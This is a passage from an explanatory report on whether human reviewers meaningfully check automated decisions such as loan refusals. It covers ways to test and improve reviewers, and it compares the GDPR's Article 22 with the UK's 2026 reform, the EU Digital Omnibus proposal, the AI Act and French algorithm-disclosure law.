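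In a sample of 100, that person would find six or seven wrong refusals on average. Scaled up to 980, this gives about 64 missed errors. Adding the 16 that Anna corrected brings the total to 80, so her catch rate is 20%. The same audit of Ben's agreements would find about eight wrong refusals in 100, too close to Anna's result to tell them apart. The bank also needs to audit overrides, which would reveal the difference because fewer than two of Ben's 20 were justified.

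### Planting errors

Finding enough real errors to test reviewers takes a long time. A quicker method is to insert cases with known answers and count how many the reviewers get right. Airports already do this with baggage screeners because real bombs and guns are so rare. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes the system, which projects pre-recorded images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. Many countries require it, and it also identifies screeners who miss too much.

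Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective. A bank that plants errors to test its reviewers can make the same mistake, since an income of zero, typed in by accident, is much easier to notice than a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. *Check the box!* (2023), an experiment on recruitment software, used more plausible errors. Its dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated a third because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' details.

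The bank should use invented applicants, so that no real person is refused for the sake of a test. Staff should know that tests take place, but not when. The bank should also include correct refusals in the test, or a clerk who overturns every refusal will get a perfect score.

A small test measures reviewers' catch rate only roughly. If reviewers catch 10 of 50 planted errors, the measured rate is 20%, but the 95% interval, a standard range of plausible true values, runs from about 11% to 33%. A result of 14 out of 50 the next quarter would therefore not prove that they had improved. Catching 40 of 200 would narrow the range to about 15% to 26%. These ranges are valid only if the cases are independent, and fifty errors planted in one clerk's files would reveal little about her colleagues.

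*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing its decisions. That is fair for a program that gets 80 of every 1,000 refusals wrong, but too harsh for one that errs once in 10,000 cases.

Asking reviewers how carefully they work cannot replace testing them. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programmers checking an AI agent's work, distinguishes perceived oversight (how thorough people think they were), behavioural oversight (what they did to check) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed a planted defect). A staff survey measures only perceived oversight, and a time log measures only behavioural oversight.

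### Comparing groups

An overall catch rate of 20% could combine a rate of 30% for men's applications with one of 10% for women's. The bank should therefore calculate its figures separately for each group, over a period long enough to give usable numbers. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example of a provider that wants every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the most successful group's. If ten men and ten women apply and four men and three women get interviews, the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the process fails, although one more interview for a woman would have made the rates equal.

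A test should also compare the reviewed decisions with those made by the program alone and by people alone. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, made both comparisons. Staff without the algorithm chose to investigate reports about Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than for other children. Staff with the algorithm produced smaller disparities than staff without it, and smaller than the researchers calculated for the algorithm deciding alone. Human review therefore does not always add prejudice, although the algorithm-only figures are estimates of what would have happened.

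Someone must also be able to act on a pattern of errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) discusses a hiring system that transcribes some applicants' speech less accurately than others'. A person handling one application can ignore the AI's evaluation and judge the applicant independently, while those who oversee the whole system can switch the evaluation off. A loan clerk who notices that a program keeps confusing people with common surnames needs a colleague who can switch it off.

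### Judging before seeing the score

Once the bank knows its catch rate, it can try to raise it. The most studied change is to have reviewers form a view before the system's output can influence them.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions that were right 75% of the time. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw them. When the AI was wrong, 8% of answers were correct with the immediate explanation and 27% with the designs that delayed it. People with no AI got 49% right.

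Overall accuracy, however, was almost the same with the delays (57%) as without them (56%). People must have lost about as many correct answers when the AI was right as they gained when it was wrong. The delays may also be unpopular with staff. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), which discusses this research, reports that users gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their overreliance on the AI.

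A test closer to official work was less encouraging. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements, with help from a fictitious AI. One group judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, and the other judged after seeing it. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66% of the first group were accurate, compared with 37% of the second. The first group then saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change their judgment. Their accuracy fell to 43%, compared with 34% for the second group at the same step, a difference too small to rule out chance. In a larger second experiment, the corresponding figures were 31% and 30%.

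Few people in the first experiment simply adopted the AI's wrong answer. Many chose "medium" probability of guilt instead. A bank clerk who must either lend or refuse has no middle option, so the drop might be different in a bank. It would still be prudent to save the clerk's first judgement and send any disagreement to someone else. Agudo and colleagues similarly recommend that a third party make the final decision.

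Professionals seem harder to sway. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read 40 X-rays with an AI's help, and eight of them had to give a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings. Those eight later changed only 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's. On the findings experts are least likely to dispute, they were more accurate than their colleagues when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). They took no longer than their colleagues. The groups were tiny and the differences small, but the differences were in the same direction as in the meal experiment.

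Judging first therefore suits a bank whose clerks are good at the task and whose program makes costly mistakes. If the program is much better than the clerks, having them rely on it less may lead to more errors. Judging first also requires the clerk to make a real decision every time, which she can't do in 63 seconds.

### Asking for reasons

If clerks had to give reasons for agreeing as well as for overriding, agreement would no longer be the easier choice, but they might not check any more carefully.

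*Check the box!* tested something close to this on 93 people, mostly students. The researchers told one group that Article 22 obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessments and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. This group felt more responsible than the others but didn't check more or choose better applicants. Another group, warned that the system could make errors, opened more of the detailed pages. They didn't choose better applicants either, though they rated their own decisions more highly than the control group rated theirs.

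The task was easy, with every group averaging more than four correct choices out of five, so there was little room to improve. Participants also didn't have to write a reason before each decision, a requirement that might have had more effect. The paper cites earlier research in which people performed better when they were answerable for how they decided, but not when they were answerable for the outcome. A form on which reviewers record what they checked may therefore work better than one on which they explain why the refusal was right.

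If a reviewer spends one minute writing on the form for each of 400 cases, the writing takes six hours and 40 minutes, nearly the whole working day. If a bank adds the form without cutting the caseload, reviewers will probably paste the same sentence into every case.

### Information the program lacks

Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, compared explaining an algorithm to people with showing them more about the task and its circumstances. People agreed with the system's final recommendations equally often either way, but those who saw the context were less inclined to over-rely on the system and better at identifying the conditions in which it went wrong.

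Extra information helps some reviewers more than others. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a 2025 study in which some judges made better decisions than an algorithm recommended. The researchers collected facts from the case reports, such as homelessness, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's advice. When they added these facts to a model, it predicted the better judges' decisions more accurately and the weaker judges' decisions less accurately. The better judges may have used such facts well, while the weaker judges may have ignored or misread them.

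The applicant is the bank's most useful source of information. Phoning everyone would be expensive, but the bank could phone those whose refusal depends on a single record, such as one unpaid debt. If that describes 200 of the 1,000 refusals and each call takes ten minutes, the calls would take one clerk about 33 hours, or nearly five working days. The bank could then plant errors to test whether the calls raise the catch rate enough to justify the cost.

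### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Another way to save time is to let the program decide when it is confident and send the rest to people. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, examine a version in which reviewers decide the uncertain cases without seeing the prediction. They measure uncertainty by entropy. If *p* is the program's estimate that an applicant will repay, its entropy is

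$$H = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 0 when the program gives one outcome a probability of 100% and 1 when it gives both outcomes 50%. It is about 0.47 for an application with a 90% chance of repayment and about 0.88 for one with a 70% chance. With a threshold of 0.8, a clerk would decide the second application but never see the first.

Sending only unclear cases to a clerk can miss errors, because a program can give a wrong decision a high confidence score. A file that wrongly includes a namesake's unpaid debt may look like a clear refusal and so never reach a clerk. Refusals sent without review also remain solely automated decisions, even if clerks review the others.

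Fairness is a further problem. Programs tend to be less certain about groups with little data, so people in those groups would wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they got. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could amount to unlawful indirect discrimination in the UK. They see less legal risk in showing reviewers every prediction and marking the uncertain ones with a yellow flag, but they don't know whether this improves decisions. They cite research by Angelova and colleagues, which found that most people's overrides either were no better than random or favoured groups that already had an advantage.

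*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) illustrates how reviewing only flagged cases can miss errors. It simulates a system in which an AI flags likely errors in American food-aid payments and people try to correct them. When reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors the AI had flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the target, and when they corrected all of them, 21 did. Adding ordinary review, which can also find errors in unflagged cases, raised the number to 24 even when reviewers corrected only 60% of the flagged errors. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they support sending reviewers a random sample of confident decisions along with the doubtful ones.

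### A second reviewer

If Anna and a colleague each catch 20% of the errors independently, together they would catch 36%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because both read the same file and a false debt in it can mislead them both. It would shrink further if the colleague saw Anna's decision first.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a cheaper arrangement. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, the decision stands, and if not, a second person decides. Using more than 41,000 human decisions from ten existing datasets, Berger and colleagues calculated that this would be 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The second person would decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

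The arrangement is more accurate overall but worse at stopping the AI's mistakes. When the first person disagreed with a wrong AI answer, the second person rejected that answer only 47% of the time, while people who received the AI's advice directly kept their own correct view in 80% of such cases. When the AI was right, people who received its advice directly accepted its correction only 34% of the time, while the second person sided with it in 71% of cases. Because the AI was right in 77% of all cases, accepting more of its correct answers outweighed letting through more of its mistakes.

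This arrangement might suit a bank that wants the fewest total errors, but a bank that has promised to protect applicants from the program's mistakes should hesitate to use it. If it goes ahead, it should use its best reviewers for the second review. Berger and colleagues found much larger gains when the second person was a strong performer, and they suggest reserving experts for cases of disagreement.

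### Smaller caseloads

Most of these changes require more of the reviewers' time. Giving each case five minutes instead of 63 seconds cuts the number a clerk can review in a day from 400 to 84, so the bank would need almost five clerks to do the work of one. That is probably why organisations prefer warnings and training, which cost far less.

The evidence that more time leads to better decisions is weaker than one might expect. In *Check the box!*, people who spent longer on the applicants' details made better choices, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. The warning led one group to open more pages, but that group's choices were no better. A clerk who is given five minutes but no new information may only reread the same false record.

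Before hiring anyone, the bank could test whether clerks catch more errors when they have fewer cases. It could randomly assign some clerks a smaller caseload for a month, plant the same errors in everyone's files and compare the share each group catches. Small tests have wide margins of error, so the bank would need to plant several hundred errors to detect anything but a large difference.

### Passing the legal test without catching errors, and the reverse

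Meeting the legal criteria for meaningful human involvement and catching errors are different results, and a bank can achieve either one without the other.

A hypothetical loan officer spends 20 minutes on every file before the answer goes out. She is well trained and free to disagree with the program, and sometimes does. But nearly all the program's wrong refusals come from other people's debts in the credit records, which she has no way to recognise. She corrects two of the 80 wrong refusals, a catch rate of 2.5%. Her decisions are still very probably outside Article 22, because a person really makes them.

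A bank's program might send out 1,000 refusals immediately. The next morning, a team might phone every refused applicant, ask about the debts on file and reverse 60 of the 80 wrong refusals. Its catch rate would be 75%, but all 1,000 refusals would be solely automated decisions because they took effect before anyone had looked at them. If the bank held each refusal until after the phone call, the same team doing the same work would probably take the decisions outside Article 22.

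## Making fully automated decisions easier to use: the UK reform and the EU proposal

Under the GDPR, a bank needs one of the three exceptions before it can refuse applicants automatically, even if it phones each of them the next morning and corrects most of its mistakes. A bank in the UK has not needed an exception since 5 February 2026, provided it keeps sensitive data out of the decision. The European Commission has proposed a smaller change in the same direction. Both reforms affect the motive for adding a human reviewer, because many organisations did so mainly to avoid needing an exception.

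### The British rule since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and calls its version the UK GDPR. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO regards this as a clarification because, under its long-standing guidance, token human involvement does not count. The meaning of "significant decision" has not changed.

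The article also requires anyone judging whether a human's involvement was meaningful to consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling. This gives British applicants some protection against upstream scores. The SCHUFA judgment doesn't bind UK courts, because the CJEU delivered it after Brexit, but a court examining a clerk's refusal must now consider how much of it came from the score. Since the court only has to consider this, a clerk who thinks about each file and nearly always follows the score might still count as meaningfully involved.

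The old Article 22 prohibited all solely automated significant decisions, with three exceptions, whereas the new articles prohibit them in only two situations. Everywhere else, a controller needs only an ordinary lawful basis for using the data. A small bank that couldn't have shown that automation was necessary can now let its program refuse people. An employer can now automate rejections on the basis of its legitimate interests, which was not one of the three exceptions.

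In return, Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant decision that is solely automated and based on personal data. The controller must tell the person about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The last three are already in the GDPR, and the duty to inform her makes them easier to use. The Act doesn't specify how much the controller must tell her about the reasons.

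The Act also doesn't require the human intervention to be meaningful. A bank might respond to a request for it by having a clerk glance at the refusal and confirm it. A court could well decide that the bank has not enabled the applicant to contest the decision, but the wording is open to argument. If organisations exploit that ambiguity, token reviews that used to take place before a decision will take place after it instead.

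### Stricter and looser versions of the rule

Article 22B still prohibits significant fully automated decisions based even partly on sensitive data unless one of two conditions is met. The first is that the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data on which the decision is based. On that wording, a British bank that wants to consider an applicant's health records also needs her explicit consent to use her payment history. The GDPR requires explicit consent only for the health records if the contract exception covers the rest. The second condition is that the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and that reasons of substantial public interest also justify using the sensitive data.

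The other prohibition applies when the controller relies on Article 6(1)(ea), a lawful basis that the same Act created for "recognised legitimate interests" such as preventing crime. Controllers using this basis don't have to weigh their interest against that of the person affected. Also letting a program make the decision would remove another point at which someone might consider that person's situation.

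The Act has separate rules for the police and other law enforcement bodies, which count a decision as significant only if its effect is adverse. These bodies may withhold all the safeguards for certain reasons, such as to avoid prejudicing an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, though the suspect may never learn of this review. Article 22C does not expressly require meaningful human involvement when a bank reviews a decision.

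The test is much easier to meet for the intelligence services. Their rules cover only "entirely automated" decisions, and a decision is not entirely automated if the process gives a human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. An officer who could have intervened every time but never did would be enough to take the decisions outside those rules. Critics of the word "solely" have long warned that a reviewer who does nothing could defeat the safeguards, and Parliament has written that result into law for these agencies only.

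### A minister can decide what counts

Under Article 22D, the Secretary of State may make regulations declaring that there is or is not meaningful human involvement in specified cases. Neither the GDPR nor its guidance gives anyone a comparable power.

A minister could use this power to close loopholes, for instance by declaring that a manager who rejects a job candidate without opening the candidate's answers isn't meaningfully involved in the decision. Employers would then have a clear rule, and the ICO wouldn't have to argue about each manager's habits. But a minister could also declare that a manager who sees the scores on a dashboard is meaningfully involved. Thousands of rejected candidates would then lose their safeguards, even if the managers had looked at nothing but the scores.

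The Act protects the safeguards better than it protects the definition of meaningful human involvement. Regulations may add to the safeguards, set out how and when controllers must provide them, or rule out inadequate measures, but may not amend Article 22C. A minister therefore can't abolish the right to contest automated decisions, but can remove a whole class of decisions from its scope by declaring their human involvement meaningful. Both Houses of Parliament must approve such regulations but normally can't amend them. When assessing a British review arrangement, it makes sense to check whether regulations already cover it before turning to the ICO's criteria.

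### The employer's choice

The ICO studied recruitment and concluded that most employers in the study were probably automating decisions without realising it. It did not tell them to hire more reviewers. Employers may either involve a person meaningfully, which takes the decision outside the rules on solely automated decisions, or automate the decision fully and apply the Article 22C safeguards.

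Before February 2026, an employer who chose automation also had to fit within an exception. Some evidently went ahead anyway. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals, by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. Zinc sells services to recruiters, but its figure suggests that many employers don't use even a token reviewer.

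Job applications often contain sensitive data, which limits the employer's choice to automate. A candidate who explains a career gap by describing an illness, for example, puts health data into the text that the tool scores. If the rejection is based even partly on that data, the employer can't fully automate the decision unless it meets one of the two conditions in Article 22B. Otherwise, it would have to keep such answers out of the tool or have a person properly assess those candidates.

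The ICO writes that meaningful involvement "can work as its own safeguard", provided every candidate receives it, not only those with the best scores. A manager can catch mistakes that are visible in the file, such as a good answer with a bad score, but not mistakes that only the candidate knows about, because a candidate rejected by a manager has no right under these provisions to point them out.

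### What the Commission proposed for Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The Commission's *Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* (2025) gives the aim as making compliance cheaper while delivering the same objectives. The package's AI Act changes passed separately in 2026, but its GDPR changes are still under negotiation.

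The Commission wanted to rewrite Article 22 in two ways. The first would change its form, replacing the right not to be subject to solely automated significant decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applies. Logically, this changes nothing, since allowing these decisions only in three cases forbids them in all others. But courts usually read exceptions to a right narrowly, and they might read the conditions of a permission more generously.

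The second change affects more decisions. Under the Commission's wording, the contract exception would apply if the decision is necessary for the contract, "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The Article 29 Working Party's test required the automation itself to be necessary. Almost any lender would qualify under the new wording, because a bank cannot lend without deciding whether to lend.

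Recital 38 of the proposal would keep some of the old test. A controller with several equally effective automated methods should use the one that intrudes least on people's privacy. But the controller would compare only automated methods, and the fact that an employee could have made the decision would no longer count against it.

The Commission says it doesn't intend to weaken protection. Its textual argument is reasonable, because the current Article 22 also refers to whether the decision is necessary, not whether automating it is. But regulators have read the exception more strictly for years. If the new wording overrides that reading, decisions they now consider unlawful will become lawful, so calling the new wording a clarification understates the change.

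The EU proposal is modest compared with the British reform. It would keep the three exceptions and the right to human intervention. It would do little for credit agencies, because they usually have no contract with the people they score, and it would not let employers rely on legitimate interests alone.

### Objections from both sides

AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the Commission was moving away from a general ban and making automated decisions easier. The claim about making them easier is stronger than the claim about the ban, because the new wording would still forbid all such decisions outside the three exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, from a network of European digital rights groups, calls the change an attempt to weaken one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions.

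The European Data Protection Board and the EDPS adopted a joint opinion on the package on 11 February 2026. As White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they opposed a different amendment, under which data would not count as personal for an organisation that can't identify the person concerned. The head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the amendment would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

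That amendment could have affected automated decisions more than the new Article 22 would. Suppose a bank replaced its applicants' names with codes and sent the files to an outside company, which returned a score for each code. If the company couldn't identify anyone, it could have argued that it held no personal data and that the GDPR, including the SCHUFA rule on upstream scores, didn't apply to it. Credit agencies know whom they are scoring, so they would have gained less. According to White, the member states have decided to keep the current definition.

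Businesses that want to automate complain of the opposite problem. *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), a letter in the German parliament's lobby register about Germany's position in the negotiations, warns that it could remain unclear whether a human decision counts as one of the alternatives when a controller compares equally effective methods. If it does, data protection authorities might carry on as before, and the obstacles to automated decisions would remain.

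This complaint about legal certainty is fair, since a lender that invests in automated lending needs to know in advance whether a regulator will tell it to use loan officers instead. The complaint is a weaker argument for removing the obstacles, because the necessity test also makes a small bank consider whether it needs full automation.

### The Council's drafts

The Council of the EU and the European Parliament must both agree before the proposal becomes law. The Council's presidency circulated five compromise texts in the first half of 2026, starting with the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) on 20 February.

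The member states soon retreated from the Commission's version. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the first compromise appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, which EDRi welcomed. By April the German lobbyists were complaining in their letter that the second compromise hardly differed from the existing article and so failed to make full automation fit for the future. The compromises probably did remove most of the reform, since both its opponents and its supporters read them that way.

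Later drafts confirm the retreat. The Council of the EU's draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), and its near-final draft of 22 June both restore the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. They also set out the rights to human intervention, to give one's view and to contest the decision, much as Article 22 does now.

But part of the Commission's idea survived in recital 38 of both drafts, where the fact that a human could have made a decision still doesn't prevent a controller from automating it. The placement matters because the provision would bind courts and regulators if it were in the article, but not in a recital. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) made a similar complaint in June about the Council's text more generally, that what remained of several reforms had largely moved into recitals and guidance.

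A recital can still have considerable effect, as the CJEU's reliance on recital 71 showed. If recital 38 becomes law, a small bank could cite it to argue that the contract exception can apply even if its clerks are available to make the decision. A regulator would reply that a recital can't change what "necessary" means in an article that the legislators left unchanged. The outcome in the Council may therefore be a smaller loss for industry and a smaller win for EDRi than each thinks.

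The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that Germany's objections concerned cookie banners and the lack of an impact assessment. White's account of the agreement covers personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, but not automated decisions.

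A lawyer who needs the Council's exact wording on Article 22 should use the agreed text, document ST 14756/26, rather than the June draft. The formatted version is essential because these documents mark additions in bold and deletions with strikethrough. A plain-text copy loses both, so words that the Council deleted can look like part of its proposal.

In March 2026 the EU's heads of government called for agreement on all such packages before the end of the year. This one will miss that deadline, since Rudl reports that Parliament expects to settle its own position only in February 2027. Parliament and the Council will then negotiate, and Parliament has previously wanted stricter wording. Until they agree on a text, Article 22 applies unchanged, and a lender cannot rely on the Commission's version.

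### Does easier automation reduce sham review?

Suppose a British bank's program refuses 1,000 loan applicants and uses no sensitive data. A proper review takes a clerk five minutes, while signing a refusal unread takes ten seconds. Handling an applicant who contests an automatic refusal takes half an hour, and 5% of them do so, which is the share of patients that Cigna expected to appeal. The bank can then organise its refusals in three ways:

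| Arrangement | Staff hours | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk properly reviews every refusal | 83 | Lawful | Lawful |
| The program refuses, and 50 applicants contest | 25 | Lawful only under an exception | Lawful without an exception |
| A clerk signs every refusal unread, and nobody gets the safeguards | 3 | Unlawful | Unlawful |

Before the reform, a bank that couldn't use an exception needed 83 hours to comply with the law, and it could save 80 of them by faking the review. It can now comply in 25 hours, so faking the review saves only about 22 and still risks a fine. On these figures, the reform cuts the time saved through faking by nearly three quarters.

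The reform also removes a reason to employ the clerks who did the job properly. The same bank can now lawfully save 58 hours by letting the program decide. Proper review takes more time until about 167 of the 1,000 applicants, or one in six, contest their refusals. These hours are invented, but proper review will take more time wherever there are many applications and few challenges.

Whether applicants lose anything when a right to contest replaces a clerk's review depends on the clerk. Ben picked his overrides at random, so replacing him would do applicants little harm. Anna corrected 16 of 80 wrong refusals, and replacing her would leave applicants worse off unless at least 16 of those 80 people contested successfully. If they contest no more often than everyone else, only four will. But an applicant who knows that a debt isn't hers has a much better reason to complain than one who can't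 afford the loan. If 30% of the wrongly refused contest and all of them win, the bank corrects 24 mistakes, including some that Anna had no way of noticing.

The case for the reform is therefore strongest where existing review is poor and people can easily contest decisions, and weakest where reviewers know things that the program doesn't and the people affected are unlikely to complain. A bank that automates its decisions should at least tell each refused applicant which facts counted against her.

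Some organisations will probably keep token reviewers anyway. Those that rely on sensitive data still face a prohibition, so they have nearly as much reason to add a reviewer as before. Others may not want to tell customers that a machine refused them. The argument from incentives also works only if organisations know that their reviewers are token. Most employers in the ICO's study sincerely described their tools as decision support, and a company that thinks it is already complying won't switch to an easier lawful alternative.

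Organisations may also have reasons to keep proper review. A bank may keep Anna because she prevents losses or because its customers like dealing with her. But where the program makes better decisions than the reviewers, dismissing them could reduce errors. The reform lets the organisation decide whether to keep them, although it pays for the reviewers and bears only part of the harm from a wrongful refusal.

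The Commission's version of Article 22 would have similar effects on European lenders, because it would let them automate decisions without proving that they need to. It would change much less for credit agencies and public authorities. If the change for lenders ends up only in recital 38, a cautious bank may keep its clerks until a court has ruled, and the motive for faking a review will remain largely the same.

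Other parts of the Digital Omnibus could make faking harder to detect. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse an access request, or charge for it, when someone abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Uber's drivers used such requests in a dispute about their jobs, and a company could have called that abuse. The Council's June draft is narrower and depends on showing an abusive intention. A study by the European Trade Union Institute found that the Commission's proposal weakens employees' data-protection rights, according to a November 2026 report by Muna Turki in *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of articles on the German news site netzpolitik.org.

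The package would also add a small incentive to have a human decide. Businesses that hold little data, such as a craftsman with a list of clients, would no longer have to tell people certain things they can be assumed to know. Both the Commission's text and the June draft deny this exemption to anyone who makes automated decisions under Article 22. Banks and large employers wouldn't qualify anyway, so the incentive would barely affect them.

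Nobody has yet measured how the UK reform has affected human reviewers. The ICO finished collecting evidence from employers just before the new articles took effect. If it returned to the same employers, it could find out how many had switched to openly automating decisions, how many had improved their reviews and how many had changed nothing. It should also ask how often rejected candidates who requested human intervention got a different answer. If almost none did, employers may have only moved token human review from before the decision to after a candidate complains.

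## Laws that protect people whether or not a human takes part

The safeguards in Article 22 and its British replacement don't apply if a human played a meaningful part in the decision. Legislators can instead base protection on the outcome, as American credit law has long done. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant its specific reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them, whether a clerk or a program made the decision. Adding a clerk doesn't remove that duty, so the law gives lenders no reason to add one for show.

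Most newer rules on automated decisions apply when a condition somewhere between "no human took part" and "the person was refused" is met, and organisations can avoid each rule in a different way.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duty | Remaining way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on the output of a high-risk system | Explain the system's role on request | The provider classifies the system as not high-risk |
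| French administrative law | A public body's decision about a person, based on an algorithm | Disclose this, and explain the algorithm on request | The body denies that the decision was based on the algorithm |
| Canada's directive | A federal system that makes or assists a decision | Duties that increase with the system's impact | The department gives the system a low impact score |
| California's regulations | A system that replaces human decision-making | Notice, access, and an opt-out or appeal | The business adds a reviewer who passes a three-part test |
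| Colorado's statute | An output that materially influences a decision | Notice, explanation, correction and human review | The organisation shows that the output made no real difference |
| New York City's hiring law | A tool that substantially assists or replaces discretion | A yearly bias audit, published in summary | The employer decides that its tool doesn't do this |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates systems according to their use. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. A bank that uses a high-risk system has duties towards its applicants even if a clerk makes every decision. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

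Under Article 14, the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer, in our example the bank, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. The GDPR doesn't require a bank whose clerk signs the refusal letter to mention the program, but Article 26 would.

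Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that a duty on providers is enough to deal with automation bias. They trace the focus on providers to the Act's origins in product-safety law. They also point out that a design likely to encourage over-reliance doesn't by itself make a system high-risk.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation if a deployer bases a significant decision on a high-risk system's output and they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right isn't limited to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an applicant refused by a clerk could discover that her namesake's debt was counted against her. But Article 86 doesn't oblige the bank to listen to her or reconsider. The bank could also argue that Article 86 doesn't apply because its clerk relied on the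 file rather than the score.

Article 6(3) contains the larger exemption. A system on the high-risk list does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work a human has already finished, checks for departures from earlier decision patterns, and preparatory tasks. A program that sorts loan documents into folders could qualify. The provider decides whether its own system qualifies, but it must document its reasoning and show it to the authorities on request.

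The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so it is much narrower than it looks. Credit scoring is profiling, so a provider can't claim the exemption by describing the score as preparation for a clerk's decision. The exemption is more useful to providers of tools that extract or summarise information, even though a bad summary can also mislead a clerk.

Most of these provisions don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The position for each article is as follows:

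- **Articles 6(3), 14 and 26** apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as lending and recruitment. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028.
- **Article 86** belongs to a different chapter, which the original Act applied from 2 August 2026 and which the Commission did not propose to postpone. But the right covers only systems that are high-risk under Article 6, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027. Anyone who wants to use it sooner should check the amended Article 113, which sets the dates.

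The Act also largely exempts systems already in use when the duties start, until someone significantly changes their design. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make theirs comply. A bank could therefore keep using an old scoring program outside the Act for years, as long as no one significantly changes its design.

### Why complying with Article 14 does not settle Article 22

A bank's system could have proper human oversight under the AI Act and still make solely automated decisions under the GDPR. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two kinds of human involvement. In the first, the system can't issue a decision until a human acts. In the second, it issues decisions by default, and a human can step in to change or stop them. They argue that Article 14 of the AI Act requires the second kind, while lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as a test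 for the first.

Suppose a bank's program sends out 1,000 refusals a day while a trained supervisor watches a dashboard. She understands the program, can reverse any refusal before it goes out, and can shut the program down, so the bank may well satisfy Article 14. But if she steps in on only three refusals, no human has assessed the other 997, and the bank needs an Article 22 exception for each.

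A provider can also breach Article 14 when Article 22 does not apply. For example, a clerk may study every file and make every decision herself, using a program whose provider never told her about its limits.

Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate, however routine, because nothing happens without it. But under the data protection authorities' guidance, a routine signature is not enough to avoid Article 22. Baum and Laux accept this kind of limit to the distinction because they are describing where a human stands in the process, and a human in the right place can still lack the information or authority to do anything useful. According to the AI Act's recitals, classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under data protection law either.

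### French administrative decisions

France has required public bodies to disclose their use of algorithms since a 2016 law on digital rights. If an authority bases a decision about someone on algorithmic processing, it must state this in the decision. On request, the authority must explain how much and in what way the algorithm contributed, which data it used and where they came from, the parameters and any weights applied to the person's case, and the operations the algorithm carried out.

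French law deals with the human's role better than Article 22 does. Citizens can get an explanation whether the algorithm contributed a little or a lot, and the explanation includes the extent of that contribution. An official can't remove the duty to explain by signing the letter, and a citizen who asks should find out how much the official added.

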